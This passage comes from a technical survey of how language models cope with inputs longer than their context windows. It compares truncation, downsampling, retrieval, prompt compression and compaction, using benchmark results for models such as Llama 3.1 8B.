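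The two groups also differed on whether to increase the training length in stages. ProLong was trained at 64K and then at 512K, but NVIDIA found that training directly at 1M gave an average RULER score of 80.2 at lengths up to 1M, compared with 77.5 when the same amount of training was split between 512K and 1M. UltraLong's much better scores on short tests are probably due in large part to chat training with mathematics and code, which ProLong's UltraChat data did not emphasize.

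The retraining results suggest that poorly trained distances are the main cause of bad retrieval from distant text, and that the choice of documents determines how much a given amount of training achieves. The results are less encouraging for tasks that need the whole input. At 128K, ProLong did no better than LEAPS's simple strategy for tracking changes, and neither STRING nor better documents improved counting much in the small models. But more training can probably help with counting too. Qwen2.5-14B-1M averaged 92.2 on RULER, so its two word-counting scores must have averaged at least 49, even if it scored perfectly on the other 11 tasks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 36 on those two tasks, though it is a smaller model.

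## Cutting a prompt that does not fit: truncation and downsampling

Many inputs are longer than the model's context window, so the user has to leave something out. Truncation removes a continuous stretch from the start, middle or end of the input. Downsampling keeps only some of the items, such as every tenth line of a log. Some programs reject a prompt that is too long, while others shorten it without a visible warning, so users do not always know that the model never received part of their document.

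### The token budget

The space for a document is what remains of the window after two deductions:

room for the document = window − instructions − tokens reserved for the answer

Suppose someone wants to put a text of 400,000 tokens, or about 300,000 words, into a 128K window. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and 4,096 reserved for the answer, the room is

131,072 − 1,000 − 4,096 = 125,976 tokens

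or 31.5% of the text. The count has to use the model's own tokenizer.

How much to reserve depends on the model and the task. *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for German public administration (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), reserved 512 tokens for windows below 4,096 tokens, 1,024 for windows up to 31,999 and 2,048 for larger ones. It reserved 8,192 for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. For other models, the reserve takes up a quarter of a 4,096-token window but less than 2% of a 128K window.

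### Three places to cut

Benchmarks differ in which part of a long text they remove. *MÖVE* and *HELMET* drop the end of a document. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drop the middle, as the earlier *LongBench v2* does. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) drops the start.

| Part removed | What remains | Tasks it damages most |
|---|---|---|
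| End | The opening, in order | Questions about outcomes, summaries of whole stories, the latest entries in a log |
| Middle | The opening and the ending | Long lists and tables, chains of events |
| Start | The most recent text | Anything that relies on early definitions, instructions or starting values |

Truncating a prompt at the start, middle or end harms tasks that require tracking changes. If the prompt records which ball lies under which cup as they are swapped, removing the start loses the original positions, removing the middle loses some of the swaps, and removing the end leaves an answer that is out of date.

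Dropping the end affects *HELMET*'s tests on novels even at their full length of 128K tokens. The median novel in its open-question test has 191K tokens, so the longest version of the test omits the last third of that novel, and the 8K version keeps only 4%. The median novel in the summary test has 154K tokens, and the reference summary covers the whole book, so even a model that read its prompt perfectly could not report how such a novel ends. This lowers every model's score, including GPT-4o's, so comparisons between models are still fair. The lawsuits have a median of 90K tokens and mostly fit, although the largest has 5 million.

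He and colleagues dropped the middle because *Lost in the Middle* had found that models use it least. That is a weak reason, since the middle may still contain the answer, and *HELMET* did not always find models weakest there. A better reason is that instructions usually come first and the question last, so cutting the middle spares both even if the software cannot distinguish them from the document. *MÖVE* protects them by shortening only the document. A middle cut also joins two passages that were not adjacent, and a short note there would at least show the model that text is missing.

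*ATLAS* tests 26 models on prompts of 8K to 1M tokens. When a prompt exceeds a model's window, Huang and colleagues remove the middle and treat the score as the model's real ability under that limit. This suits someone choosing a model for million-token inputs, who would have to cut them too, but it does not measure how well a model reads. In the tests that vary length, each range of lengths counts in proportion to its width, so the part above 128K carries

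(1,024 − 128) / (1,024 − 8) = 88%

of the weight in the 1M score. A model with a 128K window would earn most of that score on prompts with text missing. GLM-4.7, which has a 200K window, lost 60.5% of its overall score when the range grew from 128K to 1M, against an average loss of 24.3%. Some of that loss must come from the cuts.

Dropping the start makes most sense for conversations and for agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools). The latest results usually matter most for the next step, and an agent can fetch older ones again. In *LOCA-bench*, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2, with windows of 200K and 130K tokens, called tools more often than other models. Zeng and colleagues attribute this largely to truncation, which forced the models to recover earlier results. Window size cannot fully explain the difference, because two other models with 200K windows did not call tools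 unusually often. Truncation also does not explain all of the errors. The success rate of Gemini 3 Flash, which has a window of about 1 million tokens, still fell from 64% to 17% as the material grew from 8K to 256K tokens.

### The chance that the answer survives

If the facts a question needs lie evenly through the text and independently of one another, the chance that all of them survive a cut is

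chance = (share of the text kept)ᵏ

where k is the number of facts. At 31.5%, one fact survives 31.5% of the time, two together about 10% of the time and three together about 3%. Facts on the same page are not independent, of course, and usually survive or disappear together.

A model that read perfectly would therefore score 31.5% on questions that need one fact. That score would suggest that the model reads poorly, although the answer was missing from more than two thirds of the prompts. Its correct answers would also count as successes on 400,000-token texts that it never received in full.

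Models with very short windows get this credit on RULER. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) tested several such models at up to 32K tokens, and note that a model can still succeed if the needle lies in the part of the prompt it receives. Each number in brackets is a simple prediction, calculated by multiplying the score at the longest tested length that fits the window by the share of the longer prompt that fits.

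| Model | Window | 4K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 7B | 4K | 55.0 | 16.1 (13.8) | 10.1 (6.9) |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 4K | 77.5 | 25.2 (19.4) | 16.9 (9.7) |
| LLaMAntino-3 8B | 8K | 91.6 | 48.2 (45.8) | 28.5 (22.9) |
| FastwebMIIA 7B | 16K | 74.9 | 58.7 | 33.9 (29.4) |

The real scores follow the prediction but are always a few points higher. RULER includes tasks that a model can sometimes still do after the prompt is cut. The most common words in a list are usually also the most common in part of it, and a model may already know the answers to some questions.

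A low score does not show whether a model received the whole prompt. Sassella and colleagues list Moonlight-16B-A3B with a 128K window, but its scores at the three prompt lengths (92.2, 55.7 and 32.7) are much like those of LLaMAntino-3, which has an 8K window. Llama 3.1 8B, whose window could hold all three lengths, scored 95.0, 93.3 and 87.3.

A model can keep a noticeable part of its score when it sees only a small part of the prompt. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on RULER at 128K tokens. It scored 69.9 normally and 14.8 when its attention was limited to the most recent 8,192 tokens, so it kept about a fifth of its score with a sixteenth of the text. Restricting attention removes slightly less information than deleting text, because some information can still pass forward from one layer to the next.

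### Removing the middle or only the irrelevant text

Cutting a prompt may help a model by removing irrelevant text, but removing the evidence can only hurt. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, August 2026) separated these two effects. Three Claude models and GPT-5.5 answered each question with the whole prompt and then with 75%, 50% and 25% of it. In one series, Arjmandi removed text from the middle. In the other, a program identified the text that the answer depended on and removed only other text.

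The two main tests were BABILong, which hides short statements about people and objects in passages from books, and GraphWalks, the network test that Yen and colleagues also ran. The last two columns show how many points the score changed when the prompt was cut to 25% of its length.

| Test | Model | Score with whole prompt | Middle removed | Only irrelevant text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | −13.8 | +8.3 |
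| BABILong | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | −17.5 | +10.4 |
| BABILong | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7 | −43.3 | +0.8 |
| BABILong | GPT-5.5 | 92.1 | −61.3 | +1.7 |
| GraphWalks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.2 | −35.2 | +8.3 |
| GraphWalks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0 | −42.7 | 0.0 |
| GraphWalks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0 | −40.7 | −4.1 |
| GraphWalks | GPT-5.5 | 67.0 | −39.7 | +4.0 |

Removing the middle significantly lowered every model's score on both tests. Removing only irrelevant text did not significantly lower any score, and it significantly raised Haiku's and Sonnet's scores on BABILong. The same 8.3-point gain for Haiku on GraphWalks was not significant because that test had only 50 samples, compared with 240 for BABILong. Haiku's score on whole GraphWalks prompts also differed by more than 4 points between the two series, which suggests how noisy the scores are.

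A quarter of the BABILong samples contained no filler for the second method to remove, so the average gain probably understates how much removing filler helped on the other samples.

The one exception was on a third test, MRCR, where the model has to reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation. Removing only other turns of the conversation still lowered Sonnet's score by 11 points, a significant drop. Arjmandi suspects that those turns supplied useful context. Removing the middle lowered the score by 66 points.

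Arjmandi also counted how often the necessary text survived a cut in the middle:

| Prompt kept | MRCR: the right request and reply survive | GraphWalks: the answer can still be worked out | BABILong: every statement survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 74% | 38% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 52% | 24% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 26% | 26% | 0.8% |

An MRCR question depends on one passage, and the chance that the passage survives is almost exactly the share of text kept, as the formula predicts for a single fact. A GraphWalks question can depend on many links, and removing a quarter of the prompt destroyed the answer in 62% of samples. The BABILong figures overstate the damage because they are calculated as if every statement had to survive, but a question needs only a few. GPT-5.5 still answered 31% correctly when given a quarter of the prompt.

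Ordinary users cannot use the better method because it requires knowing in advance which parts of the prompt the answer depends on. In GraphWalks, the program found the relevant links by tracing the network, which is most of the task. Retrieval systems are meant to approximate this by predicting from the question which passages matter.

None of the four models was an open-weight model of 2024. The loss of evidence would be the same for any model, because it depends only on the text and how it is cut. The benefit of removing irrelevant text could well be larger for weaker models, and on BABILong the two weakest models were the ones that gained, but Arjmandi's results do not show whether this holds for Llama 3.1 8B or its contemporaries.

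### LooGLE v2 and text beyond the effective length

*LooGLE v2* (He et al., October 2025) tested models of that generation. Its 1,934 questions concern court cases, company reports, game records and program code, in texts of 16K to 2M tokens, averaging about 250K. It tested Llama 3.1 8B with between 16K and 128K tokens of each text, keeping the beginning and end and removing the middle. The average score rose from 16.04 with 16K tokens to 24.16 with 128K.

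This is consistent with Llama 3.1 8B's effective length of 32K on RULER, because extra text can still help after the score drops below the pass mark, even if the model reads that text with some errors. At 64K, the model misses the mark by only about 1 point in NVIDIA's test and about 2 in *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing* (2026), which used a much smaller sample.

For a question that needs one fact, a rough estimate of success is

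chance of a correct answer = share of the text kept × recall at that prompt length

Recall scores for Llama 3.1 8B exist at three useful lengths. The middle one comes from *HELMET*'s 128K test, measured in Llama's own tokens, and the others come from *LEAPS*. For the text of 400,000 tokens, with 1,000 tokens of instructions, they give:

| Prompt length | Share of the text kept | Recall | Chance of a correct answer |
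|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 16% | 97.3% | 16% |
| About 105,000 tokens | 26% | 95.2% | 25% |
| Full 128K window | 31.5% | 72.5% | 23% |

By this estimate, someone who cannot tell which part of a text matters should use far more than 32K tokens but less than the limit. More text helps as long as accuracy falls more slowly than the amount of text grows, which is not the case for every task. Llama 3.1 8B's citation score in *HELMET* fell by almost three quarters between 32K and 128K, which would roughly cancel the benefit of four times as much text.

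The LooGLE v2 scores need some caution. Many of its questions about games have four options, so guessing would get a quarter of them right, but Llama 3.1 8B scored between 16% and 19% on the three kinds of game question. Wrongly formatted answers may be part of the reason, and He and colleagues also stopped every answer at 512 tokens. The experiment shows that the model gained something from the additional text, but many texts were still incomplete at 128K, so we can't tell how much it would have gained from the rest.

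The version of GLM-4 9B with a 128K window averaged 25.8, and the 1M version, which needed fewer cuts, averaged 28.6. The 1M version did much better on questions about players' behaviour (45.1 against 23.2) but worse at identifying the laws that a court had cited (19.4 against 28.5). Zhipu AI trained the two versions differently, so the longer window may not have caused either difference.

On the finance questions, He and colleagues also replaced the long reports with only the values and formulas needed for the answer. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 65.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 30.3% to 52.0% for GLM-4 9B and from 8.3% to 39.3% for Mistral 7B. (The paper's text calls the short version harder, but its figures show the reverse.) This is the nearest equivalent to Arjmandi's second method for open models of that period, but it is a less clean test. The middle of the long version had been cut whenever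 it exceeded the window, so the gain combines the effect of restoring evidence with that of reducing distraction and searching. On the simplest finance task, calculating a single measure from one report, Llama did worse with the short version (52%) than with the long one (65%).

### Sampling records

Downsampling suits inputs made of many similar items, such as survey answers, transactions or log lines. If the 400,000 tokens consist of 3,175 records of 126 tokens each, about 1,000 records fit. Suppose that 40% of all records are complaints. In a random sample of 1,000, the standard error of the estimated share is

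√(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 points. The sample contains nearly a third of all the records, which reduces the error to about 1.3 points. For most purposes that is as good as reading everything. A cut that keeps the first 1,000 records might be far off, for instance if complaints became more common over the year.

The estimate assumes that the model counts correctly, but Llama 3.1 8B's counting in RULER got much worse beyond 8K tokens. A sample of 60 records would fit in 8K tokens, and its standard error is about 6 points. The smaller sample could give a better answer, because the model's mistakes may be larger than the sampling error. If the records have labels, a program that counts them would be better still.

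An exact total is out of reach with any sample. In the example, the true number of complaints is 1,270, and the estimate would typically miss it by about 40. Rare items are a greater problem, since a single fraudulent transaction has a 68.5% chance of being absent. Order and links between records suffer too, and here a random sample and a continuous cut behave very differently:

| What has to survive when 31.5% remains | Random sample | One continuous stretch |
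|---|---|---|
| One particular record | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Both of two neighbouring records | 10% | about 31% |
| At least one of five neighbouring records | 85% | about 32% |
| All five neighbouring records | 0.3% | about 31% |

Suppose a fault leaves five consecutive lines in a log. A random sample of lines will probably include at least one of them but almost never all five. A continuous stretch usually misses the fault, but when it includes any of the five lines, it nearly always includes them all. One compromise is to sample short runs of neighbouring lines. If the five lines are far apart, a random sample and a continuous stretch each have about an 85% chance of including at least one and a 0.3% chance of including all five.

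Tables that refer to each other need similar care. If someone samples 31.5% of customers and 31.5% of orders separately, the sample includes both an order and its customer only 10% of the time. Sampling customers first and then keeping all their orders preserves the links. People often downsample video by keeping frames at regular intervals, which can miss events shorter than the interval. Keeping one frame every ten seconds captures a two-second event only 20% of the time.

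*HELMET* fits its classification tests to each length by sampling more or fewer labelled examples while keeping the classes balanced. The 8K version has room for about a sixteenth as many examples as the 128K version, yet Llama 3.1 8B scored only about 13 points lower on it. Balancing keeps rare classes in the prompt, but the sample no longer shows how common each class is, so it would not suit estimating the share of complaints.

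Arjmandi's study offers some evidence on totals, although it cut out the middle of the list instead of sampling at random. In a set of tasks from the Oolong benchmark, the model has to name the most or least frequent label in a long list. After a cut to 25%, the correct answer for the remaining items matched the answer for the whole list in 73% of samples. Even with nothing removed, the recalculated answer matched the official one only 94% of the time, so a few of the mismatches come from the calculation rather than the cut.

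Arjmandi then graded the models on only the items they had received, and none of the three Claude models' scores changed significantly between the whole list and a quarter of it. For a user who wants to know about the whole list, the items left after the cut may have a different answer, and the model may also get the answer for those items wrong.

### What to report after a cut

Cutting is one of several ways to handle a question that does not fit, and the choice of method can change a score more than the choice of model. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, gives its policy for each test. RULER is not run at lengths that exceed a model's window or the memory of a 16 GB graphics card. On two other tests, questions that are too long count as wrong, and on another, the middle of the prompt is removed.

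If half the questions in a test fit in a model's context window and the model answers 60% of those correctly, leaving out the rest gives a score of 60%, and counting them as wrong gives 30%. Shortening the rest to fit gives 40% if the model answers 20% of them correctly. All three scores are accurate, but readers need to know which method produced a score to interpret it.

A study that shortens its prompts should therefore report:

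- The window, the tokenizer, the length of the instructions and the number of tokens reserved for the answer. *Voltic* (2026) states that its limits of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens include 128 for the answer, and it also gives the average length of the actual prompts, which need not fill the limit.
- Which part it removed, whether it protected the instructions and the question, and whether it marked the gap.
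- How many prompts it shortened and by how much, with separate scores for whole and shortened prompts.
- How often the necessary evidence survived, where the test makes this possible to check, and how well the model does with no document at all.
- For a sample, how it chose the items, how many it kept, how much the score varied between repeated samples, and whether the correct answer refers to the sample or to the full data.

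## Shortening a prompt that would fit: retrieval, compression and compaction

Users may shorten a prompt that already fits in the context window, because small models often use long prompts poorly and each token takes time and memory to process. When a question pointed to the relevant text, many small models of 2024 did better with 16K to 32K tokens of selected text than with a full window. Llama 3.1 8B gained less from selection than most, and on some tests it did better with the full text.

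### How retrieval works

Retrieval selects passages by their relevance to a question. The software first cuts the text into chunks, typically of 100 to 1,200 tokens. An embedding model, which is usually much smaller than the model that answers, turns each chunk into a vector, so that chunks with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same with the question, and the software then scores each chunk by the angle between the two vectors:

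score = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

Here q is the question's vector and c is the chunk's. The highest-scoring chunks go into the prompt with the question. Some systems add a re-ranker, a model that reads the question and a chunk together. This is slower than comparing vectors but usually more accurate.

If the retriever ranks the necessary passage too low, the model never receives it. This is especially likely with two-step questions, like those in HotpotQA, because the passage with the final answer may not mention the film, person or place named in the question. Chunks also lose their context, so one that begins "She refused" is of little use without the name in the previous chunk. The wrong passages a retriever picks are often the most distracting kind, because it selects text that resembles the question.

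Adding passages to the prompt makes it more likely to include the answer but also adds distractors. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) found that with a strong retriever, performance first rose and then fell as passages were added. With a weak retriever, performance improved more steadily, though sometimes only a little. A strong retriever probably puts the answer among the first few passages, so most of the later ones look relevant but don't contain it.

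The order of the chunks can matter too. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (2024) tested Llama 3.1 70B on questions about novels, using 128 retrieved chunks of 128 tokens each. The model scored 44.4 when the chunks kept their original order and 38.4 with standard retrieval. With eight chunks, the order made little difference.

### Retrieved passages or the whole text

*Retrieval meets Long Context Large Language Models* (Xu, Ping and colleagues, October 2023) found that a model with a 4K window and simple retrieval did about as well as one with a window extended to 16K. *ChatQA 2* (Xu, Ping and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on questions about novels of more than 100,000 tokens. With retrieval, the models received five 1,200-token chunks, or 6,000 tokens in total. ChatQA 2 8B is NVIDIA's own extension of Llama 3 8B to a 128K window.

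| Model | Open questions, whole text | Open questions, 6,000 tokens | Multiple choice, whole text | Multiple choice, 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B-200K | 12.2 | 17.7 | 38.4 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 15.4 | 59.0 | 64.6 |
| ChatQA 2 8B | 43.5 | 41.5 | 64.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5 | 23.4 | 75.6 | 79.0 |

Retrieval doubled Yi-34B's multiple-choice score, so the model must have made poor use of the full novels. For Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval halved the score on open questions but raised the multiple-choice score by almost 6 points. A few passages may be enough to choose between four options but not to answer an open question.

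Six thousand tokens was probably too little. Qwen2 72B averaged 46.7 on the two tasks with five chunks (6,000 tokens), 53.0 with 20 chunks (24,000 tokens) and 52.2 with the whole text. Xu and colleagues did not report this comparison for the 8B models. *LongBench v2* (2024) found a larger advantage for retrieval on its own questions, where Qwen2.5 scored 4.1 points higher with 32K tokens of retrieved text than with the full 128K window. GPT-4o, however, did slightly better without retrieval.

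Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and fine-tunes models, found by contrast that Llama 3.1 8B did no better with retrieved chunks than with the whole text, averaged over all tasks. For *A Guide to Improving Long Context Instruction Following on Open Source Models* (December 2024), its engineers tested the model on LongBench, whose texts reach about 35,000 tokens. They cut each text into 200-character chunks and gave the model between 5 and 500 of them, selected either by a basic retriever or by OpenAI's embeddings with GPT-4 as a re-ranker. The result held for both methods at every number of chunks, and more chunks generally gave better results.

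The best retrieval set-up used 500 chunks, or about 25,000 tokens. Each text had only 100 to 700 chunks, so this set-up kept all of the shorter texts and at least 70% of the longest ones. It did better than the whole text on two sets of questions about passages, but there was usually little reason to select chunks from texts of this length. This is consistent with Llama 3.1 8B's effective length of 32K on RULER. Scale AI still considered retrieval more reliable for inputs above about 64,000 tokens, particularly with older models.

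*U-NIAH* (2025) advises users of 7B and 8B models to use retrieval instead of long prompts. That advice is too broad, because the paper's tests hide needles in unrelated text, which makes it unusually easy to select the relevant passages. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) proposes choosing between retrieval and a long prompt for each question. This relies on the model to judge how much information it needs and whether its own answer is good enough, which small models may not do well.

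### Estimating the best amount of text

The best amount depends on the model, the retriever and the documents. Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization*, therefore estimated it separately for each combination. They used SummHay, a set of 92 tasks in which a model has to summarize what about 100 documents say on a given question. The documents for one task come to roughly 118,000 tokens. The method has five steps:

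1. Take a random quarter of the tasks.
2. Have five models, including Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and ProLong, each write three summaries from the full set of documents.
3. Keep the three of these 15 summaries that agree best with the rest, and use them in place of human-written references.
4. Have the model under test write summaries from 8K tokens of retrieved text, then 16K, and so on up to 80K, and score them against those references.
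5. Choose the shortest length whose score is within one standard deviation of the best.

Scores measure how far two summaries contain the same facts. For the final comparison, Pratapa and Mitamura used SummHay's own reference summaries. Qwen2.5 7B has a window of 131,072 tokens, but the earlier benchmarks suggest three different lengths for it:

| Basis for the length | Tokens | Score, smaller retriever | Score, larger retriever |
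|---|---|---|---|
| Full window | 131,072 | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| *HELMET*, summaries | 65,536 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| *RULER* | 32,768 | 36.4 | 36.8 |
| *HELMET*, long-document questions | 16,384 | 37.6 | 36.9 |
| The study's own estimate | 24K or 16K | 37.2 | 36.9 |

The new method scored higher than the full window and two of the three benchmark figures, but it did not beat the third, 16K. With the smaller retriever it chose 24K and scored 0.4 points below the 16K setting. With the larger retriever it chose 16K, so the two scores are identical. Repeated runs of one set-up varied by about a point, so Qwen2.5 7B did about equally well from 16K to 32K. At 64K, most of the benefit of shortening the prompt was gone.

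For Llama 3.1 8B, the 32K context length suggested by the RULER benchmark gave higher scores than the lengths the method chose. With one retriever, the method chose 40K and scored 34.5, compared with 34.9 at 32K. With the other, it chose 56K and scored 33.7, compared with 35.1 at 32K. The method probably sampled too few tasks, because with the larger retriever it also reached 35.1 when it used at least three quarters of the tasks.

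All the small models with 128K windows did better with retrieved text, at the length the method chose, than with the full input. Phi-3 mini improved from 11.0 to about 30 and Llama 3.2 1B from 17.7 to about 25, while Llama 3.1 8B gained about 1 point or less. However, SummHay favours selection because OpenAI's models wrote its documents around a list of planned facts, and each task includes a question to search with.

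### Compressing the prompt

Prompt compression shortens the text itself. *Characterizing Prompt Compression Methods for Long Context Inference* (Jha, Erdogan and colleagues, July 2024) compares three approaches. Extractive compression keeps whole passages and drops the rest, much as retrieval does. Abstractive compression has a model rewrite the text more briefly. Token pruning deletes individual words or parts of words.

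LongLLMLingua, a token-pruning method, uses a small language model to measure how much the question helps to predict each token:

relevance = perplexity without the question − perplexity with the question

It first drops the least relevant chunks, then the least relevant tokens from the remaining chunks. The result may be ungrammatical, and losing a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

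Jha and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and DBRX on nine LongBench datasets, with average lengths from 2,600 to 30,000 tokens. Extractive compression with a re-ranker was usually best, and could cut prompts to as little as a tenth of their length with little loss. It improved answers to questions that combine several documents. GPT-3.5 gained 7.9 points on one dataset with less than a seventh of the text, and Mixtral gained 7.2 on another with about a quarter. LongLLMLingua was usually among the worst. Token pruning was more competitive on summaries, which draw on many parts of a text.

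Small models did the rewriting in abstractive compression. In the test below, Llama 3 8B shortened passages to 1–4% of the original prompt's length, and GPT-3.5 answered from the result. Llama either rewrote each passage without being given the question, or was given the question and summarized the selected passages.

| Dataset | Whole prompt | Rewritten without the question | Rewritten with the question |
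|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFieldQA (single documents) | 54.8 | 41.6 | 47.4 |
| Qasper (research papers) | 44.5 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 53.5 | 43.5 | 48.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (several documents) | 40.7 | 42.8 | 45.4 |
| MuSiQue (several documents) | 26.7 | 28.7 | 28.8 |

Llama's rewriting lost important information on three of the five datasets, although it helped on the other two. The rewriting was better on all five when the prompt included the question, but then each new question needs a new summary. It was also hard to make the small models write summaries of a given length.

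Even a compressor that keeps whole passages can fail when an answer depends on links between them. In another test, a model turned questions into database queries using only the table descriptions that the compressor kept. Raising compression from 1.6-fold to 4.3-fold lowered overall accuracy from 67% to 56%, and accuracy on queries that combined several tables from 63% to 37%.

None of these models had a window above 32K, so the study cannot show how compression compares with a full 128K prompt. Scale AI also tried a compressor, Microsoft's LLMLingua-2, on Llama 3 8B, which has an 8K window. On most tasks, cutting out the middle of the text worked better. On code, both methods did worse than cutting off the end.

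### Compaction and running summaries

Compaction is used mainly for agents, whose prompts grow with every command and result. When the conversation reaches a set length, the model writes notes on its progress, and the software starts a new conversation with only the original task and the notes. The process repeats whenever the new conversation reaches that length.

Anything missing from the notes is lost, and later rounds can lose more. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that records coin tosses. Notes of fixed length cannot hold an ever-longer sequence of tosses, so the agent will eventually be unable to report an early one. Keeping the full history in a searchable file solves this, provided the agent knows when to search it.

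They found that the best notes contain the task almost word for word, the current state of the work, the next steps, the conditions for finishing, and exact values or where to find them. Ordinary summaries make worse notes because they give too much weight to whatever the history repeats.

An earlier study shows that small models could do badly at summarizing in stages. In *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, Pratapa and Mitamura (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B the SummHay documents in four ways. One was a running summary, similar to compaction, in which the model read one document at a time and updated its summary after each. In another, the model summarized every document separately and then combined the summaries in stages. One of the researchers also picked the best and worst summaries for 62 tasks, allowing ties, without knowing which method had produced each summary.

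| Method | Score | Times rated best | Times rated worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, up to 32K tokens | 35.3 | 45 | 4 |
| Whole input, up to 128K tokens | 33.9 | 28 | 10 |
| Running summary | 23.2 | 18 | 21 |
| Merged summaries | 16.0 | 13 | 44 |

The running summaries often contained the right facts but lost them as the model read less relevant documents. The merged summaries became vaguer at each stage and dropped names and numbers. For one set of news articles, an early summary correctly reported that Venezuela's ambassador to Italy had resigned because he could not pay his staff, but the final version described only the country's crisis and diplomatic efforts to resolve it.

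Llama 3.1 70B did no better overall, with 19.7 for running summaries and 17.3 for merged ones, so model size was not the main problem. Every intermediate summary had the same length limit as the final one, and longer intermediate summaries would probably have kept more information.

### The case against long prompts

In *You don't need long context* (November 2026), Belcak and colleagues argue that long prompts are unnecessary for the tasks people use them for. They also point to the cost of serving each generated token, which was 3.6 to 7 times as high with a 256K window as with a 16K one.

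The experiments also tested whether shorter prompts reduce accuracy. For long inputs, the model searched documents stored as files for words and read short extracts, with compaction as a fallback. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the agent's history was compacted. The table compares results with a 16K-token limit to results with the full document or history.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.5, full | Claude Opus 4.5, 16K | GPT-5.6 Sol, full | GPT-5.6 Sol, 16K |
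|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 68.8 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| *LongBench v2* | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| Loong (reports, legal cases, papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR (sets of documents) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| *RULER*, 256K and 500K | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |

Compaction changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 points across six sets of agent tasks and several limits. On long inputs, searching the files lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points and often raised it substantially.

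The gains on long inputs may not come only from the shorter prompt. On Loong, Opus wrote 0.3 million tokens in total when it received the full documents and 6.7 million when it searched them, so it had far more room to work through each question. On LongBench v2, it wrote about the same amount either way, and its accuracy hardly changed. The RULER inputs were also too long to fit in Opus's 200K-token window.

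Lower serving costs do not necessarily reduce the customer's bill. At ordinary prices per token, compaction to 16K cut the SWE-bench bill for Opus from $420 to $313 but raised it for GPT-5.6 Sol from $168 to $203. The much larger savings in the paper depend on the assumption that providers would charge less for shorter windows.

For users of small models, the main limitation is that both models in the table are far stronger than any small model of 2024. They can choose good search terms, notice when a search has missed something and write useful notes. Belcak and colleagues also tried compaction on five open-weight models from 2026, in versions with reduced precision. These are the SWE-bench results for three of them:

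| Model | Full history | 32K limit | 16K limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.2 | 65.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 53.0 | 40.4 | 3.6 |

All five models lost accuracy with a 16K limit, but at 32K three of them lost less than 1 point or improved slightly. Qwen 3 Coder Next's accuracy collapsed at 16K mainly because the model wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between compactions.

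The study did not test open-weight models on searching long documents and included no models from 2024. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 might search for the wrong words or stop too early, and Llama 3.1 8B's running summaries suggest that it would take poor notes. A separate retriever avoids these problems because the small model only has to read the retrieved text.

### Tasks that need the whole text

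Selection works when something identifies the relevant text. A request to summarize a novel doesn't indicate which passages to retrieve, and Xu and colleagues did not apply retrieval to that task. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) summarizes similar results from LaRA, a benchmark that compares retrieval with supplying the full text. Full text was better for reasoning and comparison, while retrieval made models better at declining questions that the text could not answer. But retrieval cannot establish that a contract never mentions something, because the retriever may have missed the clause.

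Counting items and tracking changes both require every relevant entry, so a retriever that returns only the 20 best matches is unsuitable. An exact word search can work, because a program scans the whole file and the model reads only the matches. In one of Belcak and colleagues' tests, both closed models used this method to recover nearly all of 32 marked numbers scattered through long texts. But a word search would not find every sarcastic review in a collection, so a model has to read all the reviews.

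A user who wants a count from 128K tokens of reviews could split them into 16 prompts of 8K and add up the results. Llama 3.1 8B counted far better at 8K than at 128K in RULER, and splitting would also take only about a sixteenth of the attention comparisons. Splitting works less well for summarizing a whole novel or searching a case file for contradictions, because the importance of one passage may depend on another hundreds of pages away.
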